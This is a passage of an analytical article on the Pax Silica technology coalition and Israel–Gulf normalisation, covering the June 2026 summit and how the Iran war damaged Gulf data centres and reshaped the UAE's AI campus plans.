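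Saudi Arabia has taken a similar position, and Shapiro thinks it would now need to see much more progress towards a Palestinian state than it would have accepted before the war in Gaza. Public opinion in many Arab countries has also turned sharply against normalisation, even as people have become more aware of the threat from Iran. Opening an Israeli embassy would attract public attention that a government can largely avoid when it signs a technical text on supply chains.

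#### The sceptics

Jewish Insider opens its article on the interview by warning that the two signatures do not mean Israel and Qatar are moving towards closer ties, let alone diplomatic relations. Shapiro is more sympathetic to the general approach. He advised Congress not to treat the Abraham Accords as the only route to regional integration, and to support other groups and projects as well. But he wanted those efforts to accompany progress in Gaza and the West Bank, not replace it.

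Other critics questioned whether the new members belonged in the coalition. An opinion article in The National Interest (2026) agreed with Helberg that Washington could do without purity tests, but called a "come-one, come-all approach" misguided. The objection is about security rather than diplomacy, but it conflicts with the normalisation argument, which is strongest when the coalition admits countries that don't already get along.

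In July, Asher Fredman of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, proposed a different arrangement to Congress. He wanted legislation to establish an "Abraham Accords Critical-Technology Partnership", according to *Islamic Extremism Requires New Abraham Accords, Expert Witnesses Tell Congress* (Rodriguez, 2026). Judging by its name, the partnership would presumably favour countries that had already joined the Accords. Technology would then be a reward for normalisation, whereas Helberg offered it first and hoped that normalisation would follow. Fredman's approach would have given Washington more leverage over Qatar, but Qatar might have stayed away.

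### The June summit

Officials from Israel, Qatar and the UAE attended the second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026. Erez Askal attended for Israel, and Saeed Al Hajeri led the Emirati delegation, which included G42 and MGX. Ahmed Al Sayed represented Qatar, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar participates in Pax Silica Summit* (2026). That article dates the summit to June 23 to 25, but Japan's official account gives June 25 and 26.

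The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the Emirati delegation met separately with the Israelis, the Qataris and others. There seems to be no public record of a meeting between the Israelis and the Qataris. The UAE could be a useful go-between, since it has relations with both, but the ministry doesn't say it played that role.

#### Helberg, Askal and Al Hajeri

Helberg appeared with Askal and Al Hajeri on the margins of the summit at what he called the "first trilateral economic dialogue" between the United States, Israel and the UAE. He posted a photograph of the three men in front of their countries' flags, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

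Israel and the Gulf states do not appear to have signed anything together. Jewish Insider doesn't mention a three-way agreement, and the Emirati foreign ministry's account of the summit omits the trilateral dialogue. No joint project or date for a second session seems to have been announced, though the first meeting could still be useful if it leads to regular ones.

Helberg's message with the photograph was also more modest than his earlier claims. He wrote that the Abraham Accords had shown that "peace builds prosperity", and that Pax Silica was showing how shared supply chains build "shared economic security". The first claim fits the UAE's experience better than his argument about Qatar, where prosperity was supposed to build peace.

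None of the new ventures he announced that day was specifically between Israel and a Gulf state. They included PaxPass, an application meant to speed up shipments of goods for the AI industry, and an economic security zone in Kazakhstan. The venture that came closest to bringing the two sides together was the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University for entrepreneurs and engineers from Pax Silica countries. Israelis and Qataris could in principle study there together.

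#### The statement signed by 35 countries

Thirty-five countries and regions signed the AI Opportunity Statement, the summit's main document. In the full text (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*), the signatories "support", "aim", "plan", "seek" and "endeavor", and they set no budget or deadline. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

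The signatories would like to help venture capital move across borders and encourage companies to invest in data centres together. Such investment could connect Israel and the Gulf, because Israel has many technology start-ups and the Gulf states have large investment funds. But the text they signed doesn't mention the Middle East or give any investor a reason to choose a partner there.

Bahrain's ambassador to Washington, Shaikh Abdullah bin Rashid Al Khalifa, signed the statement with Helberg on June 25, during a visit by Shaikh Nasser bin Hamad Al Khalifa, Bahrain's national security adviser. nasser.bh's *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (2026) presents the text as a statement between Bahrain and the United States, and doesn't mention the other signatories or Pax Silica. Bahrain had official relations with Israel, so it had no need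 to hide the other signatories. The omission suggests that these documents appeal to Gulf governments mainly as a link with Washington.

### The Iran war and the Gulf's AI plans

The summit opened eight days after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end their war. On July 7, the day before the ceasefire collapsed, Arab News' *Qatari and Irish FMs discuss Middle Eastern stability after US-Iran detente* (2026) still described the memorandum as having ended more than 100 days of conflict.

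| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| March 2 | Amazon confirms drone damage to three data centres in the UAE and Bahrain |
| Late March | Iran threatens sites linked to 18 companies |
| April 8 | A two-week ceasefire begins; Washington later extends it indefinitely |
| June 17 | The United States and Iran sign the memorandum |
| July 8 | The ceasefire collapses after Iran attacks ships in the Strait of Hormuz |
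| September | Reports emerge that the UAE is revising its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Early December | The US blockade of Iran and attacks on shipping continue |

#### The damage to Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Even if most of a data centre's computers survive an explosion, they can't run without electricity and cooling, and water can ruin them.

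Cloud companies normally protect their customers by keeping copies of data at several sites in the same region. This works well against a fire or power cut in one building, but less well against an enemy that can hit two or three buildings within days.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged". Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reports that at the end of April AWS still expected the work to take several months and had suspended billing in the region. The data centres were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

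These were commercial cloud facilities, not part of the UAE-US AI Campus. There appears to be no public record of damage to the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi.

#### Iran's list of targets

In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared sites in the Middle East linked to 18 companies legitimate targets. According to Foreign Policy's *Will the Iran War Evaporate the Gulf’s AI Oasis?* (2026), 17 of the companies were American, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Palantir, and the other was G42. Amazon wasn't on the list, although Iran had already struck its data centres, so companies left off the list couldn't assume they were safe.

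The list revealed a danger of Helberg's "silicon statecraft", because Iran treated a site's connection to American technology as a reason to attack it. Gulf governments have long faced a similar problem with American military bases, and Shapiro reports that many of these governments are now reconsidering the risk of hosting them.

Foreign Policy asked the companies about their plans, but all declined to comment or didn't reply. Technology experts were more reassuring at a forum in early June, during the ceasefire, where participants heard that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from investment in the Gulf (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). So far that seems broadly right, since Washington and American companies continued to make AI deals in the region throughout the autumn. But companies that stay can still build more slowly or pay more for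 insurance and protection.

#### A different kind of campus

Iran had named the AI data centre project in Abu Dhabi as a target, according to Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. The UAE's reported decision to replace the single campus with smaller sites suggests that it took the threat seriously. Stan treats that decision as settled, but the people who spoke to Reuters called it likely.

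A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), gives more detail of what officials were considering:

- placing some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data centres, inside mountains;
- installing missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming equipment;
- using blast-resistant concrete;
- adding backup power and cooling.

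Spreading out the data centres limits the damage from any one attack. If the UAE divided the four gigawatts planned after the first phase equally among eight sites, losing one site would remove a tenth of the five-gigawatt total. But each site would need its own defences, power connection and cooling, and the strikes on Amazon show that an attacker can hit several places in quick succession.

Spreading chips across several sites also works better for answering users' questions than for training very large models. Training takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so companies prefer to keep them close together. The campus was meant to provide fast responses to nearly half the world's population, and smaller data centres could still do much of that.

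The war also threatened the income behind the Gulf's AI investments. From March, Iran repeatedly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which particularly affected Qatar's gas exports. In October the Gulf was "on edge" over possible new American and Israeli strikes, according to *Will the Iran war resume before the US and Israeli elections?* (Watkins, 2026). CBS News reported in *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* that on December 3 Iran claimed another oil tanker had hit a mine in the strait, and President Trump said the American blockade was working without "major force".

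### What the war did to relations with Israel

The war brought Israel and the UAE closer, at least in air defence. Israel sent the UAE its Iron Dome system, which intercepts rockets and other short-range threats, along with Israeli personnel to operate it. It was the system's first deployment outside Israel or the United States. Shapiro argues that cooperation at this level would have been impossible without the 2020 diplomatic agreement. If he is right, normalisation made deeper cooperation possible, rather than resulting from it.

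But the war also gave Gulf leaders new reasons to distrust Israel. According to Shapiro, many of them point to Israel's strike on Doha and its advocacy of a war that brought destruction to their territory. They now have to weigh Israel's help in countering Iran against the danger that Israel itself will destabilise the region.

A quarrel between Saudi Arabia and the UAE makes closer ties between Israel and the Gulf states harder. It began in late 2025 over political and economic rivalry and continued even though Iran was an enemy of both. Because Israel is close to the UAE, governments that want Saudi support may hesitate to move closer to Israel. A successful partnership between Israel and the UAE could therefore make Saudi recognition of Israel less likely, at least while the quarrel lasts.

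The war strengthened the case for the India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor, which would allow goods to bypass the Strait of Hormuz. Shapiro considers it the integration project most relevant to the Gulf's new security concerns, although it has stalled since October 2023. The route would give the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Jordan a practical interest in stable relations with Israel, but it would not pass through Qatar.

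Israel and Arab states that don't recognise it have other places to meet. In September, representatives of 24 countries, 12 of them in the Middle East, held talks in Washington on Iran, Gaza, Lebanon and the Strait of Hormuz. Some participants came from countries without diplomatic relations with Israel, according to *Israel, Arab states meet at secretive Washington summit* (Eichner, 2026). The subjects were far more sensitive than chip supplies, so these governments evidently didn't need a technology coalition to talk to Israel.

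Qatar, meanwhile, signed a defence pact with neighbouring Saudi Arabia in early December, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026).
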